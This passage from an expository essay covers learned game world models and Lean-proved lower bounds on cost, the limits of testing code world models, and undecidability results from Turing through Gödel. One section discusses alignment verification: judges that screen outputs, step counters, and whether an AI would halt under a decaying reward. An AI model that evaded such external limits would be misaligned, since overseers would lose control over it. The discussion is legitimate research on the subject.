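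Merging rules also involves inductive inference. In another game, moving into a wall uses up energy, but the agent had recorded this on only two levels. Under its first hypotheses, a blocked move used energy only on those two levels, while under the merged rule it did so on every level. Both fitted the recorded moves. On screens the agent had never seen, the first hypotheses were consistent with 67–70% of real moves, and the merged rules with more than 99%. The broader generalisation was right, but a Lean proof could not have established this in advance.

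AWM, using Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5, completed all 183 levels of the 25 games and scored 99.9 out of 100. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100 on the same games without Lean proofs, so an agent can play well without them. However, an agent does need a proof to establish that a level is unwinnable, because even a thousand failed attempts would not rule out a way to win.

### Proving a lower bound on cost

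When every move has a cost and the player has a limited budget, one way to show that a level is unwinnable is to prove that every winning sequence costs more than the budget. AWM can do this with a potential, a function V that gives each state of the game a number and satisfies two conditions:

- For every legal move from a state w to a state w′, V(w) is at most the cost of the move plus V(w′).
- In every winning state, V is at most 0.

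The first condition means that V never falls by more than a move costs. Suppose that moves with costs c₁, …, cₙ lead from the starting state w₀ to a winning state wₙ. Applying the condition to each move in turn gives:

V(w₀) ≤ c₁ + … + cₙ + V(wₙ)

Since V(wₙ) is at most 0, the total cost is at least V(w₀).

For example, suppose a corridor has four squares, numbered 0 to 3. A block starts on square 1, a key lies on square 0, and the exit on square 3 opens only if the block has the key. Each move to a neighbouring square uses 1 unit of the player's budget. Let V be 3 − *k* when the block is on square *k* with the key. Without the key, let V be 3 + *k*, because the block must go *k* squares left to get the key and then 3 squares right to the exit. Every move changes V by 1, so V never falls by more than the move uses, and V is 0 when the block reaches the exit with the key. At the start V is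 3 + 1 = 4. Every winning sequence therefore uses at least 4 units, so a player with a budget of 3 cannot win.

Lean needs to check only the two conditions, so the values of V can come from any program, even an unreliable one.

Suppose square 0 also has a spring that throws the block to square 2 at a cost of 1, and the agent never found it. A player can step left, use the spring and step right, at a total cost of 3. The proof is still valid for the agent's own rules, but in the real game the spring lowers V from 3 to 1 at a cost of only 1, which breaks the first condition. The agent's conclusion that nobody can win would still be true if the budget were 2, but false if it were 3.

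Planning programs use a similar device called an admissible heuristic, an estimate that never exceeds the true remaining cost. *LeanPlan* (2026) describes AI agents that wrote such heuristics, with Lean proofs, for all 13 types of planning problem they tried. In *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (2026), AI models wrote general solution methods for 12 of 13 types of problem and proved in Lean that these methods always work. Both projects started from human-written rules, whereas AWM's agent had to learn the rules, so its proofs could go wrong in the way the corridor example did.

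### Two unwinnable levels

Pan and colleagues tested this on a game in which a player steers a block past walls and gates to an exit. The player can also cast spells by clicking patterns on a panel. The spells change the block's size, teleport it, or fire a shot that opens a gate. Each move or click deducts 1 unit, completing a spell deducts 1 more, collecting fuel gives back 10, and the winning move deducts nothing.

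The researchers rearranged levels 4 and 5 and searched every position that the game's program could reach, 905,587 on level 4 and 1,423,609 on level 5. A win required at least 19 units on level 4 and 36 on level 5. They then "sealed" the levels by setting the budgets to 18 and 35, one unit too low to win.

AWM, now using Claude Opus 5.5, played each sealed level in three separate runs of up to eight attempts. For comparison, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra did the same with ordinary programming tools instead of AWM. After every attempt, the researchers asked the agent whether it could still see a way to win, and why.

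All six AWM runs produced Lean proofs that the level was unwinnable under the learned rules. None of the other twelve runs did, but the researchers had asked only the AWM runs for a Lean proof and had given them a template. The minimum costs the agents reported are a better comparison.

| | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | 18 | 35 |
| True minimum cost | 19 | 36 |
| AWM | 20, 19, 19 | 37, 36, 47 |
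| Claude Opus 5.5 | none given | 47–49, 43, 42 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 22, 22, none given | none given |

Pan and colleagues count four of AWM's six bounds as right, against one for Opus 5.5 and none for Astra. AWM's run reached its bound of 37 by counting the winning move, which the game does not. They accept the bound because no player could discover this rule on an unwinnable level. They accept Opus's 42, which it gave in its own units, for the same reason.

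These samples are small. If AWM made no difference to Opus, and the five right answers were spread at random over the twelve runs, a split at least as uneven as four to one would happen about 24% of the time. Pooling both comparison models gives stronger evidence, since AWM would then get four or more of the five right answers by chance only about 2% of the time.

Astra's error on level 4 shows why a lower bound needs a proof. Astra found a route with a cost of 22 and assumed, without proof, that no route had a lower cost. A winning route shows only that the minimum cost is no higher than that route's cost.

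### Where the two wrong bounds came from

AWM's bounds of 20 and 47 also had valid proofs, but those proofs started from incorrect rules. On level 4, the agent had missed that a player can collect fuel by growing onto it. When the large block walks, the game checks for fuel only under its top-left quarter, but when a small block grows, the game checks the whole area it now covers. On level 5, a shot failed to reach its target and the agent concluded that shots had a limited range, but terrain had blocked the shot. Both explanations fit that failure but lead to different predictions about other shots.

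In these two runs, the researchers told the agent only that the game could be won below its bound, without giving the lower figure or identifying the false rule. They also told it to look for less restrictive rules that still fitted the record and to test them in the game. Within four more attempts, the agent had found and corrected the false rule in both runs and proved new bounds. The bound of 20 became 19, and the bound of 47 became 37, which again counted the winning move. All six bounds were then correct. Astra received similar feedback and corrected both of its bounds, though without proofs, while Opus 5.5 without AWM corrected neither of its two wrong bounds.

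The feedback came from people who had already found the answer by searching the game's program. In a truly unknown environment, nobody can tell an agent that its bound is too high.

Lean could not have provided this warning. In separate tests, the researchers deliberately introduced errors into three models. Their Lean-based checks caught all 12 invalid certificates, but none of the 18 false rules or the 6 theorems about the wrong goal or the wrong version of the model.

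A proof can still help people decide which rules to test. The researchers took an accurate model of level 4, made one rule false, and gave Claude the model, a valid proof based on it and access to the game. Claude had 50 moves to find a case the model predicted wrongly. It succeeded in 16 of 42 runs when it had only the rules and the evidence for each, 29 when it also had a list of the rules that the proof used, and 30 when the researchers told it which rule was false. Random moves succeeded in 12 of 42 runs. Level 5 was much harder. Even with 5,000 moves, Claude succeeded in only 1, 3 and 5 of 21 runs under the same three conditions, respectively.

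The test may exaggerate the value of the list, because the researchers chose false rules that changed the model's minimum cost, and a proof about cost is likely to use such rules. The test also didn't cover rules missing from the model. The tank's engineer could not have learned about the leaking seal from any list of rules, since her model had no rule about it.

### True conclusions from a false model

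Both wrong bounds were higher than the budgets (20 against 18, and 47 against 35), so the proofs led by valid steps from a false model to the true conclusion that nobody could win the sealed level. This raises the question of whether someone who read one of these proofs, saw that the learned rules fitted every recorded move, and believed the conclusion would know that the level was unwinnable.

Gettier's cases suggest that they would not. *The Gettier Literature* (2007) describes a related example by Keith Lehrer. Smith has excellent evidence that Nogot, a colleague, owns a Ford, and deduces that someone in his office owns a Ford. In the usual version, Nogot does not own one, but another colleague in the office does, and Smith has no evidence about that colleague's car. Smith's conclusion is true and he has good reasons for it, yet most philosophers deny that he knows it.

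One explanation is that a person who knows something only by deducing it from a premise must also know the premise. This principle, called counter-closure, is the converse of closure. Ted Warfield challenged it in 2005 with the example of a speaker who counts 53 people at his talk and concludes that his 100 handouts will be enough. He counted one person twice and only 52 are there, but he still seems to know that he has enough. In *Knowledge From Falsehood*, Turri reports an experiment in which people attributed knowledge in a case like this, even though they judged that the premise was false and that nobody knew it.

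Montminy argues in *Knowledge Despite Falsehood* that the false premise is not essential in such cases, because a nearby truth, for which the person also has good evidence, is enough to justify the conclusion. For the speaker, that truth could be that about 53 people are present. He would have had to miss 48 people for his conclusion to be false, and careful counting makes such a large mistake very unlikely.

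The reader of AWM's proof has no such margin. The conclusion on level 4 would be justified by a nearby truth, that no winning sequence needs less than 19 units of fuel. But the only evidence for this is a set of rules that omits a way to collect fuel, and each collection gives back 10 units. Correcting the rule happened to lower the bound by one, and had it fallen by two, the level would have been winnable. The reader is in much the same position as Smith, because the conclusion is true for reasons that have little to do with the evidence.

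If the budget had been 19, the rules that gave a bound of 20 would have implied that a winnable level was unwinnable. The two level 4 runs with a bound of 19 would not have led to this error.

The researchers also chose only levels that nobody could win, so an agent that called every level impossible would have been right every time. To test the verdicts, someone would have to mix in otherwise identical levels with budgets of 19 and 36.

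### When a proof about the model holds for the game

Pan and colleagues state a condition under which a proof carries over from a learned model to the real game. The model is a "sufficient cover" of a task if it reproduces, step by step, every optimal winning sequence of moves in the game. When moves have costs, the optimal sequences are those with the lowest total cost. If the model contains one of these sequences at its real cost, the minimum cost in the model cannot be higher than in the game. Any lower bound proved for the model then also holds for the game.

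A sufficient cover is less demanding than a sound abstraction, which must allow every real move. A sufficient cover of the corridor could omit a slow lift that the optimal route never uses, but it could not omit the spring. It could also allow moves that the real game forbids, since extra moves can lower the minimum but never raise it. This is why the researchers warned the agent that a model stricter than the game was "the dangerous direction".

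It is hard to establish that a model meets the condition. Checking it directly requires knowing the most efficient winning routes, and on a sealed level the agent can never complete one. Applying the definition to the sealed level does not help either. If the level is unwinnable, there are no winning sequences to reproduce, so every model is a sufficient cover, however bad. If the level is winnable, a model in which nobody can win is not a sufficient cover. So once the agent has proved that a level is unwinnable in its model, asking whether the model is a sufficient cover is the same as asking whether the level is really unwinnable.

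The researchers instead tested the proofs on the game's program. They generated every move a player could make from the opening position within the budget, and checked whether these moves satisfied the conditions each proof relied on, such as V never falling by more than a move's cost. Five of the six proofs passed, counting the corrected versions of the two with wrong bounds. The level 5 proofs needed changes first, because the learned models had left out some real moves, such as a block turning on the spot when its way is blocked. None of these moves was on a lowest-cost route, so the researchers could extend the proofs to cover them without changing the bounds.

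The proof that failed was one of those with the right bound of 19. Its model let the block collect fuel where the game does not, and left out a refund. So a right answer does not show that a proof's premises are true of the game.

Anyone with the game's program can run this check, but they can also find the minimum cost by searching, as the researchers had already done. The tank's operator has no program that contains every move the pump could make.

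### Models that pass every test

An agent without the game's program can only check its model against more play. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) shows how such a check can miss a rule that often decides who wins. The paper is about code world models, programs that predict how an environment will change. A language model typically writes one from a description of the rules and some recorded play, and a planning program then uses it to search for good moves. Developers often accept a code world model if it correctly predicts the result of every move in a sample of random games.

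Aguilar Martín added a rule to a chess-like game played on a 5 × 5 board. If both generals survive until the 100-turn limit, the player with more pieces wins. The rule decided only 76 of 3,000 random games (2.5%), because random games usually end early. It decided about half of the games between competent programs.

If a rule affects each random game with probability *r*, the probability that it affects none of *N* independent games is (1 − *r*)ᴺ, as with the tank's clean record. This rule has about a 36% chance of affecting none of 40 games. By the rule of three, a tester would need about 120 games for a 95% chance of seeing the rule at least once. For a rule that affects one random game in 10,000, the tester would need about 30,000. Aguilar Martín estimates the expected harm from relying on the test by multiplying the probability that the rule affects none of the test games by the harm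 its absence does in play.

A version of the game without the tiebreak rule was right about at least 98% of the positions that a planner visited, but the few it got wrong decided games. A planner that used this version scored 40.4% against an opponent with the full rules, compared with 49.5% for an equal opponent. When language models wrote the program from rules that omitted the tiebreak, 9 of 20 versions passed the test. In all nine cases, the sample contained no game decided by the tiebreak. Planners that used these versions scored 34.5%.

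More examples did not lead the language models to infer the missing rule. In a small follow-up test with continuous motion, reported in *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026), Claude failed to repair any of three incomplete models and kept returning to the version it had started with. AWM found both of its missing rules, perhaps because it could choose its own experiments and knew that its bounds were too high. The projects used different AI models and games, so we cannot tell from them why AWM succeeded.

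Which games a model is tested on can matter more than how many. Aguilar Martín built Beacon, a small game of hidden information, and a flawed model of it. The model passed 8,156 checks on random play, but a player using it lost every game. Replacing one of the 2,000 random games in the test with a game by a competent player exposed the flaw. But that player used the correct model, which an agent in an unknown environment does not have.

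A small enough game can be tested at every reachable position, and such a test is itself a proof. Aguilar Martín compared a code world model of noughts and crosses with the real game at all 5,478 reachable positions and found no difference that could affect a planner's choices. The random tests had also worked well on small games when the language model had the complete rules, so the danger lies in rules that come up often in skilled play but seldom in random play.

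In this field, "verified" sometimes means tested rather than proved. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026) accept a program if it runs without errors and keeps certain declared properties true on a set of test cases. They state that passing this test does not show that the program's rules are correct. When a small language model wrote the programs, every one passed, although none was right in every case. They use accepted programs to generate training examples for other AI models, and warn that a program with a subtly false rule would be a "confidently-wrong teacher".

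### How far the results extend

In AWM's small, deterministic games, the same action in the same state always has the same result, and the player sees the effects of each move immediately. Pan and colleagues have not tested the method where outcomes are random, effects are delayed or much of the state is hidden, and their figures come from their own experiments. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) is mainly a plan for research on agents that would learn models suitable for proofs and measure how much those models differ from the environment.

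The games are also convenient because their rules normally stay the same. An agent that discovers the true rules of a game can rely on them for the next move, whereas the tank's operator has to allow for corrosion and rising ponds. The researchers did change one game's rules after the agent had learned them, so that each click altered 110 or 146 cells instead of 38. The old rules conflicted with all 4,031 moves in the changed game. This would let an agent detect the change, as a run-time monitor does, but only after it had made a move. A player can then restart the level, but the tank's operator cannot undo an overflow.

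## Predictions that no procedure can derive from an exact model

The two unwinnable levels were small enough that anyone with the game's true rules could find the minimum cost by searching every position. But for some systems, even a perfect model does not give a general method of prediction.

Suppose someone connects the tank's pump to a computer with unlimited memory. While the computer runs a certain program, the pump delivers 1 unit a minute. If the program ever finishes, the pump delivers 5 units a minute from then on. The drain removes only 4, so the tank will overflow if and only if the program finishes. Even if the operator has the program's complete text and the pump, drain and sensor all work perfectly, no method can determine, for every possible program, whether the tank will ever overflow.

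### The halting problem

A program halts on an input if it stops after finitely many steps. The halting problem is to determine whether any given program halts on any given input. A class of yes-or-no questions is decidable if one algorithm always stops with the right answer, and undecidable otherwise. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that the halting problem is undecidable.

Suppose there were an algorithm H that took the text of any program and any input, always stopped, and correctly answered "halts" or "runs forever". We could then write a program D that takes the text of a program P and does the following:

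1. Use H to find out whether P halts when its input is its own text.
2. If H answers "halts", loop forever.
3. If H answers "runs forever", stop.

When D runs on its own text, it loops forever if H predicts that it will halt, and halts if H predicts that it will run forever. H is wrong in both cases, so no such algorithm exists. Putnam's diagonal argument about methods of prediction works the same way.

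Turing's theorem rules out a single algorithm that correctly decides whether any given program halts, but it can still be possible to prove whether a particular program does. Moore (1990), in *Unpredictability and Undecidability in Dynamical Systems*, describes a machine that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem and halts only if it finds one. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. In 1990 nobody could show whether the machine would halt. Andrew Wiles proved the theorem a few years later, so we now know that the machine runs forever.

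Anyone can show that a program halts by running it until it stops, but people need a proof to show that it runs forever, as they did for the unwinnable levels.

### Rice's theorem

Henry Rice showed in 1953 that the difficulty extends far beyond halting. His theorem concerns properties that depend only on which output, if any, a program gives for each input. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can determine for every program whether it has the property.

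The proof shows that an algorithm for any such property would also solve the halting problem. Consider a program that runs forever on every input, and suppose that it lacks the property. (If it has the property, the same argument works for the opposite property.) Choose some program Q that has the property. To find out whether a program P halts on an input *x*, write a new program R that does two things with any input *y*:

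1. Run P on *x* and ignore the result.
2. Run Q on *y* and give its output.

If P halts on *x*, R always reaches the second step and computes what Q computes, so R has the property. If P runs forever on *x*, R never gives output, so R lacks the property. An algorithm that could decide whether R has the property could therefore decide whether P halts on *x*, which no algorithm can do for every P and *x*.

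For example, no algorithm can determine for every program whether it answers "open the drain" to every reading of 80 or more. An engineer can still prove that her own program does. The theorem does not apply to questions about a program's text, such as whether it contains a loop, or to questions with a time limit, such as whether it halts within 1,000 steps on a given input. We can answer the latter by running the program for that many steps.

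### A particle that computes

The tank's behavior was undecidable only because it had a computer attached. Moore showed that a single moving particle can itself act as a computer.

His argument uses Turing machines, which are simple models of a computer. A Turing machine has a finite number of internal states and an endless tape of symbols. At each step it reads one symbol, and a fixed table determines what it writes, which state it enters next and whether it moves left or right. Turing machines can carry out any computation that an ordinary programming language can express.

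Moore wrote the machine's state and its tape as one sequence of symbols, endless in both directions. The left half gives the digits of one coordinate of a point in a square, and the right half gives the digits of the other. Each step of the machine changes a few symbols near the middle and then shifts the whole sequence one place. The corresponding operation on the square divides it into a finite number of blocks, stretches each block in one direction, squeezes it in the other and moves it.

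Curved mirrors can do this to the path of a particle. The particle passes up through one block of the square, bounces off that block's parabolic mirrors, and returns to the square from below at the point that represents the machine's next step. The machine halts if and only if the particle eventually passes through a certain region, so no algorithm can determine, for every starting point, whether the particle will ever reach that region, even if the starting point is known exactly. The same is true of whether its motion will repeat. Moore added that a smooth field of force could replace the hard mirrors.

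*Two-Dimensional Billiards Are Turing Complete* (2025) gives a similar result for a flat table. A single table works for all Turing machines, and the ball's starting point determines which machine it simulates and with which input.

These results depend on infinite precision. In a square 1 metre wide, with one base-3 digit per symbol, someone who can place the particle to within the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, can choose only about 21 symbols in each direction. Her positioning error determines the rest of the tape. The results also depend on unlimited time, because the question is whether the particle will ever reach the region.

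### Chaos and cost

Undecidability is different from chaos, in which small errors grow until a prediction is useless. Suppose a model repeatedly doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole-number part. Any error doubles at each step, so an error of one in a million ruins the prediction after about 20 steps. But if the starting number is exactly 0.3, the sequence is 0.3, 0.6, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, and then repeats the last four values forever. In binary, doubling moves every digit one place to the left, so anyone who has all the digits can find the state after a million steps by looking a million places along.

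Moore compares the computing particle with a related chaotic system. More precise measurements of a chaotic system allow longer predictions, and many long-term questions about it have easy answers. Even exact knowledge of the computing particle's starting state isn't enough to predict its long-term behavior, and in general the only way to find out what happens is to follow the motion step by step. A system can also be undecidable without being chaotic in the usual sense. In Moore's examples, small errors typically grow more slowly than in chaotic systems.

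Some predictions are decidable but take too long to compute to be useful. Whether the tank with the computer will overflow in the coming year is decidable, because the operator can simulate one year of the computer's work. But if her own computer is no faster, the simulation will also take a year. A version of Turing's argument shows that she cannot always avoid this. Suppose an algorithm could predict, for every program and every number *t*, whether the program halts within *t* steps, and always took far fewer than *t* steps. A program could then run the algorithm on itself, get the prediction before step *t*, and do the opposite, so the prediction would be wrong.

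A real computer also has limited memory, so if it never halts, it must eventually return to an earlier state and then repeat itself forever. In principle, someone can therefore always determine whether it halts by watching for a repeated state. But a memory of one million bits has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible states, far too many to check.

### The spectral gap

A quantum system can have only certain energies. Its spectral gap is the difference between the lowest energy and the next lowest, and it determines much of how a material behaves near absolute zero. *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap* (Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf, 2015) considers square grids of particles in which every particle interacts with its neighbours according to the same rules. It proves that no algorithm can determine from the rules whether the gap persists as the grid grows without limit.

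"Undecidability of the Spectral Gap" constructs a set of rules for each whole number *n*, based on a universal Turing machine, which can run any program. If the machine halts on input *n*, the infinitely large grid has a gap of at least 1 above its lowest energy. If the machine runs forever, the grid is "gapless", meaning its possible energies continue upwards from the lowest one without a break.

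To do this, they arranged for the grid's lowest-energy state to encode the whole history of a computation, with some extra energy if the computation halts. With a single computation, this extra energy shrinks towards 0 as the grid grows. They therefore added a pattern of tiles that never repeats and contains squares of ever larger sizes, each with its own copy of the computation. If the computation halts, every square large enough for it to finish contributes some energy. Larger grids contain more of these squares, so their total energy grows without limit. Another part of the construction converts this difference in energy into the presence or absence of a gap.

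This result requires an infinite grid. For a grid of any finite size, a computer can in principle calculate the energies from a finite table of numbers, as precisely as anyone wants.

Physicists often calculate the gap for larger and larger grids and extrapolate, which is a form of inductive inference. Some grids in this construction look gapless as they grow, until a gap of 1 suddenly appears at a certain size. No algorithm can compute that size from the rules in every case. Cubitt and colleagues concluded that extrapolation from finite sizes "must fail in general". Extrapolation could still work for ordinary materials. Cubitt and colleagues described their models as highly artificial, with a very large number of possible states for each particle, and did not know whether the result would survive small changes to the rules.

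Researchers later proved a similar theorem for chains of particles, but this version is fragile. Its rules use markers to divide a chain into segments, and the energy advantage of adding a marker shrinks extremely fast as the segments get longer. Castilla-Castellano and Lucia (2026), in *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D*, add a small energy penalty to every marker. However small the penalty, the problem becomes decidable, because it is enough to check chains up to a certain length, which depends on the penalty but not on the program. An undecidable model can therefore be arbitrarily close to a decidable one, though this result does not show that the grid version is equally fragile.

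### Fluids that compute

A speck carried by a fluid can also simulate a computer. In *Constructing Turing complete Euler flows in dimension 3*, Cardona, Miranda and colleagues (2020) built a steady flow that repeatedly carries the speck through a disc. Each time the speck returns, its position on the disc represents the next step of a Turing machine. No algorithm can determine, for every starting position, whether the speck will ever enter a given region.

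The construction is designed so that the starting position encodes only the machine's program and input. With infinitely many digits available, someone could otherwise write the machine's entire future into the position, and even a flow that only shifted digits would then appear to compute.

Their fluid has no viscosity, and it flows in a three-dimensional curved space whose distances they chose to suit the flow. Other work removes some of these idealisations:

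- *Towards a Fluid computer* (2024) describes a flow in ordinary, infinite space, still without viscosity. Part of the construction tolerates disturbances, but only if they fade quickly enough far from the centre.
- Dyhr, González-Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Turing complete Navier-Stokes steady states via cosymplectic geometry*, allow any amount of viscosity, but they have to change the distances in the space, generally by a large amount.
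- *Turing universality of the incompressible Euler equations and a conjecture of Moore* (2021) treats flows that change over time, in a space that may need as many as 10³⁵ dimensions.

The constructions that follow a speck through a steady flow still require its exact starting position. David Wolpert, who proved some of the no-free-lunch theorems, called limits of this kind "inviolable" (Quanta Magazine, 2025). They are for the ideal models, but in a real fluid, measurement errors and random disturbances would usually make long-term predictions fail well before undecidability became relevant.

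### How verifiers work within the limit

Engineers have several ways to verify programs despite Rice's theorem.

One option is to limit the number of steps. In bounded model checking, software translates the question "can anything go wrong within *k* steps?" into a large logical formula and searches for values that make it true. If there are none, nothing can go wrong in the first *k* steps, but there is no guarantee about step *k* + 1. This would be enough for an operator who wanted a guarantee for one day, if the formula was small enough to solve.

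Engineers can also use a programming language that allows only loops whose number of passes is fixed before they start, like the loop that added up ten readings. Every program in such a language halts, but some computations become impossible to write. For example, no such language can express a program that runs every program in the language, since a version of Turing's argument would then produce a contradiction. Lean and Rocq also require functions used in proofs to terminate, because a function that never finished could make it possible to prove a falsehood.

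A third approach is to over-approximate what a program does and accept that the answer will sometimes be "unknown". Suppose a controller contains these lines:

```
x := reading
z := x - reading
if z ≠ 0: open the inlet fully
```

If the reading stays the same throughout, *z* is always 0 and the inlet never opens. But a verifier that records only the range of each quantity has a range of 0 to 100 for both *x* and the reading, so it calculates a range of −100 to 100 for *z*. It cannot rule out that the inlet opens, so it returns "unknown". A more detailed analysis would record that *x* equals the reading and approve the program. Developers can keep making such improvements, but Rice's theorem implies that any verifier that always stops and never approves a bad program will fail to approve some good ones.

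Finally, whoever writes a program can supply a proof that it is safe. George Necula and Peter Lee developed this idea, called proof-carrying code, in the 1990s. The user's computer checks the proof instead of having to determine whether the program is safe. Checking always takes a finite number of steps, and the computer refuses to run any program without a valid proof. Some safe programs will have no proof, but an engineer who cannot prove that her design is safe can choose a different one. Rice's theorem is therefore a much smaller obstacle for her than for someone who has to judge programs written by strangers.

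### AI systems built to halt

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) apply this reasoning to AI in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. They imagine a "judge", a program that classifies any output as acceptable or unacceptable for a given input. Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can determine for every AI system whether all its outputs are acceptable. Melo and colleagues argue that developers should therefore build systems from parts with proven properties and ensure that every system halts.

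An ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of calculations for each input, so it always halts. If its input is *L* bits long, someone could in principle run it on all 2ᴸ inputs and apply the judge to every output. It takes less computation to apply the judge while the system is in use and replace any unacceptable output with a safe one, much as the gatekeeper did for the tank.

Loops can remove the guarantee. A language model writes a reply piece by piece until it produces an end marker. It might never produce one, so developers set a maximum length. An agent that repeatedly calls the model may run forever even if each call halts. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a fixed number of steps.

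They acknowledge that a system that halts can still be misaligned, and that a decidable question can take far too much computation to answer. They also note that real computers have finite memory, so questions about them are already decidable in theory. In practice, a step limit can make checking easier, but only if the limit and the number of possible inputs are small enough.

The claim that guaranteed halting makes other properties decidable holds only if the size of the input is also limited. Consider a program that accepts any whole number *n*, runs some program P for *n* steps, and outputs "bad" if P has halted by then and "good" otherwise. This program halts on every input, but it outputs "bad" for some *n* if and only if P halts. No algorithm can therefore determine, for every P, whether the program that runs it always outputs "good".

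Halting is not necessary for safety either. The tank's controller is meant to run for as long as the tank is in use, and the two-case proof covers every minute without assuming that the controller will ever stop. Melo and colleagues also propose giving an AI a reward that falls over time, so that stopping eventually becomes its best option. But the AI is guaranteed to stop only if it maximises that reward, and they showed that no algorithm can check that sort of property for arbitrary systems. A counter outside the AI's control does not have this weakness.

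*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* uses the same mathematics to argue, more pessimistically, that any AI expressive enough for general intelligence will behave in undecidable and unpredictable ways. If an AI can run any program on request, no algorithm can predict its response to every request. But a safety property of a system that contains such an AI may still be easy to prove, as it was for the tank with a gatekeeper.

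### Does induction do better where proof runs out?

An operator who cannot prove that a program runs forever can still watch it. Suppose she guesses at the start that it will run forever, and changes her guess only if it halts. For every program, she changes her guess at most once and ends up with the right one. But if the program does run forever, what she has observed never shows that her guess is final. If she follows a computable rule that always tells her at some point to stop watching and commit to her current guess, Turing's theorem implies that she will be wrong about some program.

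The busy beaver problem, which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962, concerns how long an observer would have to watch a machine before concluding that it will never halt. S(*n*) is the greatest number of steps taken by any Turing machine with *n* states and two symbols that starts on a blank tape and eventually halts. S(4) is 107. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) reports that S(5) is 47,176,870. The record-holding machine's complete rules fit in a table with ten entries, but someone who watched it for 47 million steps and concluded that it would never halt would have been wrong.

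Researchers had known about this machine since 1989, but they could not rule out that another five-state machine ran for longer before halting. In 2024, an online collaboration finished a proof that none does. The proof determines whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts, and the proof assistant Coq checked it. Given this theorem, a record of a five-state machine still running after 47,176,870 steps is enough to conclude that it will never halt.

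No algorithm can compute S(*n*), the largest number of steps that any halting *n*-state machine takes from a blank tape, for every *n*. If one existed, we could tell whether any machine halts on a blank tape by running it for S(*n*) steps. This would solve the halting problem, since extra states can write any input onto the tape first. An algorithm that gave only an upper limit on S(*n*) would also be enough, so S(*n*) eventually grows faster than any function a computer can calculate. For some larger machines, no proof from the usual axioms of mathematics can show whether they halt. An observer who guesses that such a machine runs forever may well be right, but neither watching it nor a proof from those axioms can confirm the guess.

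Long records can also mislead people about questions that proof can settle. In 1919 George Pólya suggested that, for every whole number *x* ≥ 2, at least half of the numbers from 1 to *x* have an odd number of prime factors. Repeated factors are counted separately, so 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three. Let L(*x*) be the count of numbers up to *x* with an even number of prime factors minus the count with an odd number. Pólya's conjecture is that L(*x*) ≤ 0 for every *x* ≥ 2.

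Tanaka (1980), in *A Numerical Investigation on Cumulative Sum of the Liouville Function*, calculated L(*x*) for every *x* up to a billion. The conjecture holds from 2 to 906,150,256 and fails at 906,150,257. By Laplace's rule of succession, an observer who had checked each number in turn would have put the chance of a failure at the next one at about one in 906 million. She could have made a better estimate from the values of L, because L was 0 at 906,150,256 and changes by 1 at every step, so the next value had to be 1 or −1. But she would have had little warning earlier, since L never rose above −1,497 between 100 million and 900 million.

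A proof showed that the Pólya conjecture was false before any search found a counterexample. MathWorld's *Pólya Conjecture* reports that Colin Haselgrove disproved it in 1958, and that Sherman Lehman found the first explicit counterexample, 906,180,359, in 1960. Haselgrove had shown that L(*x*) must be positive for infinitely many values of *x*, but he did not identify any of them.

The Mertens conjecture is a similar case. Among the numbers up to *n* that have no repeated prime factor, some have an even number of prime factors and the others have an odd number. The conjecture is that the sizes of these two groups always differ by less than √n when *n* is greater than 1. *Disproof of the Mertens Conjecture* describes a check of every *n* up to 7.8 billion that found no exception, yet the conjecture is false.

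Mathematicians still use numerical evidence to decide which conjectures are worth trying to prove. As with the games used to test a world model, which numbers they check can matter as much as how many. Pólya's conjecture fails for about 305,000 of the first billion numbers. Checking every number from 2 to 900 million would have found no counterexample, while checking roughly 9,800 numbers chosen at random from the first billion would have had a 95% chance of finding at least one.

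## Incompleteness and trust in the axioms

A proof refuted Pólya's conjecture despite a long record that had seemed to support it, but every proof starts from axioms. Mathematicians can derive nearly all their results from a list of axioms about sets called ZFC, after Ernst Zermelo, Abraham Fraenkel and the axiom of choice. In 1931 Kurt Gödel published two theorems about lists of this kind. They imply that if ZFC is consistent, it cannot settle some questions about whole numbers and cannot prove its own consistency.

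### Gödel's two theorems

A theory is a list of axioms together with everything that follows from them. The first theorem applies to any theory T that meets three conditions:

- A computer program can list the axioms.
- The axioms imply enough arithmetic, including basic facts about adding and multiplying whole numbers.
- T is consistent.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains that if a consistent theory T has axioms that an algorithm can list and includes a certain amount of arithmetic, some statement in its language can be neither proved nor disproved in T. The second theorem says that T cannot prove its own consistency. It requires T to be slightly stronger, so that T can carry out ordinary reasoning about its own proofs.

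Gödel's incompleteness theorems apply only to axioms that include enough arithmetic. Axioms for whole numbers with addition but no multiplication can settle every question that can be stated in their language, and so can Alfred Tarski's axioms for Euclidean geometry.

Gödel gave every statement and every proof a code number. Checking a proof is mechanical, so "this number encodes a proof of that statement" becomes a claim about arithmetic. He then constructed a statement that is true exactly if it has no proof in T. *The Busy Beaver Competition* (2009) gives a version with a machine M that works through all the proofs in T and halts if it finds a proof that M never halts. Such a machine exists because a program can obtain a copy of its own text.

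Suppose T proves that M never halts. Then M eventually finds this proof and halts. T can also prove that M halts, by following M's steps to the end, so T is inconsistent. Therefore, if T is consistent, M never halts and T cannot prove it.

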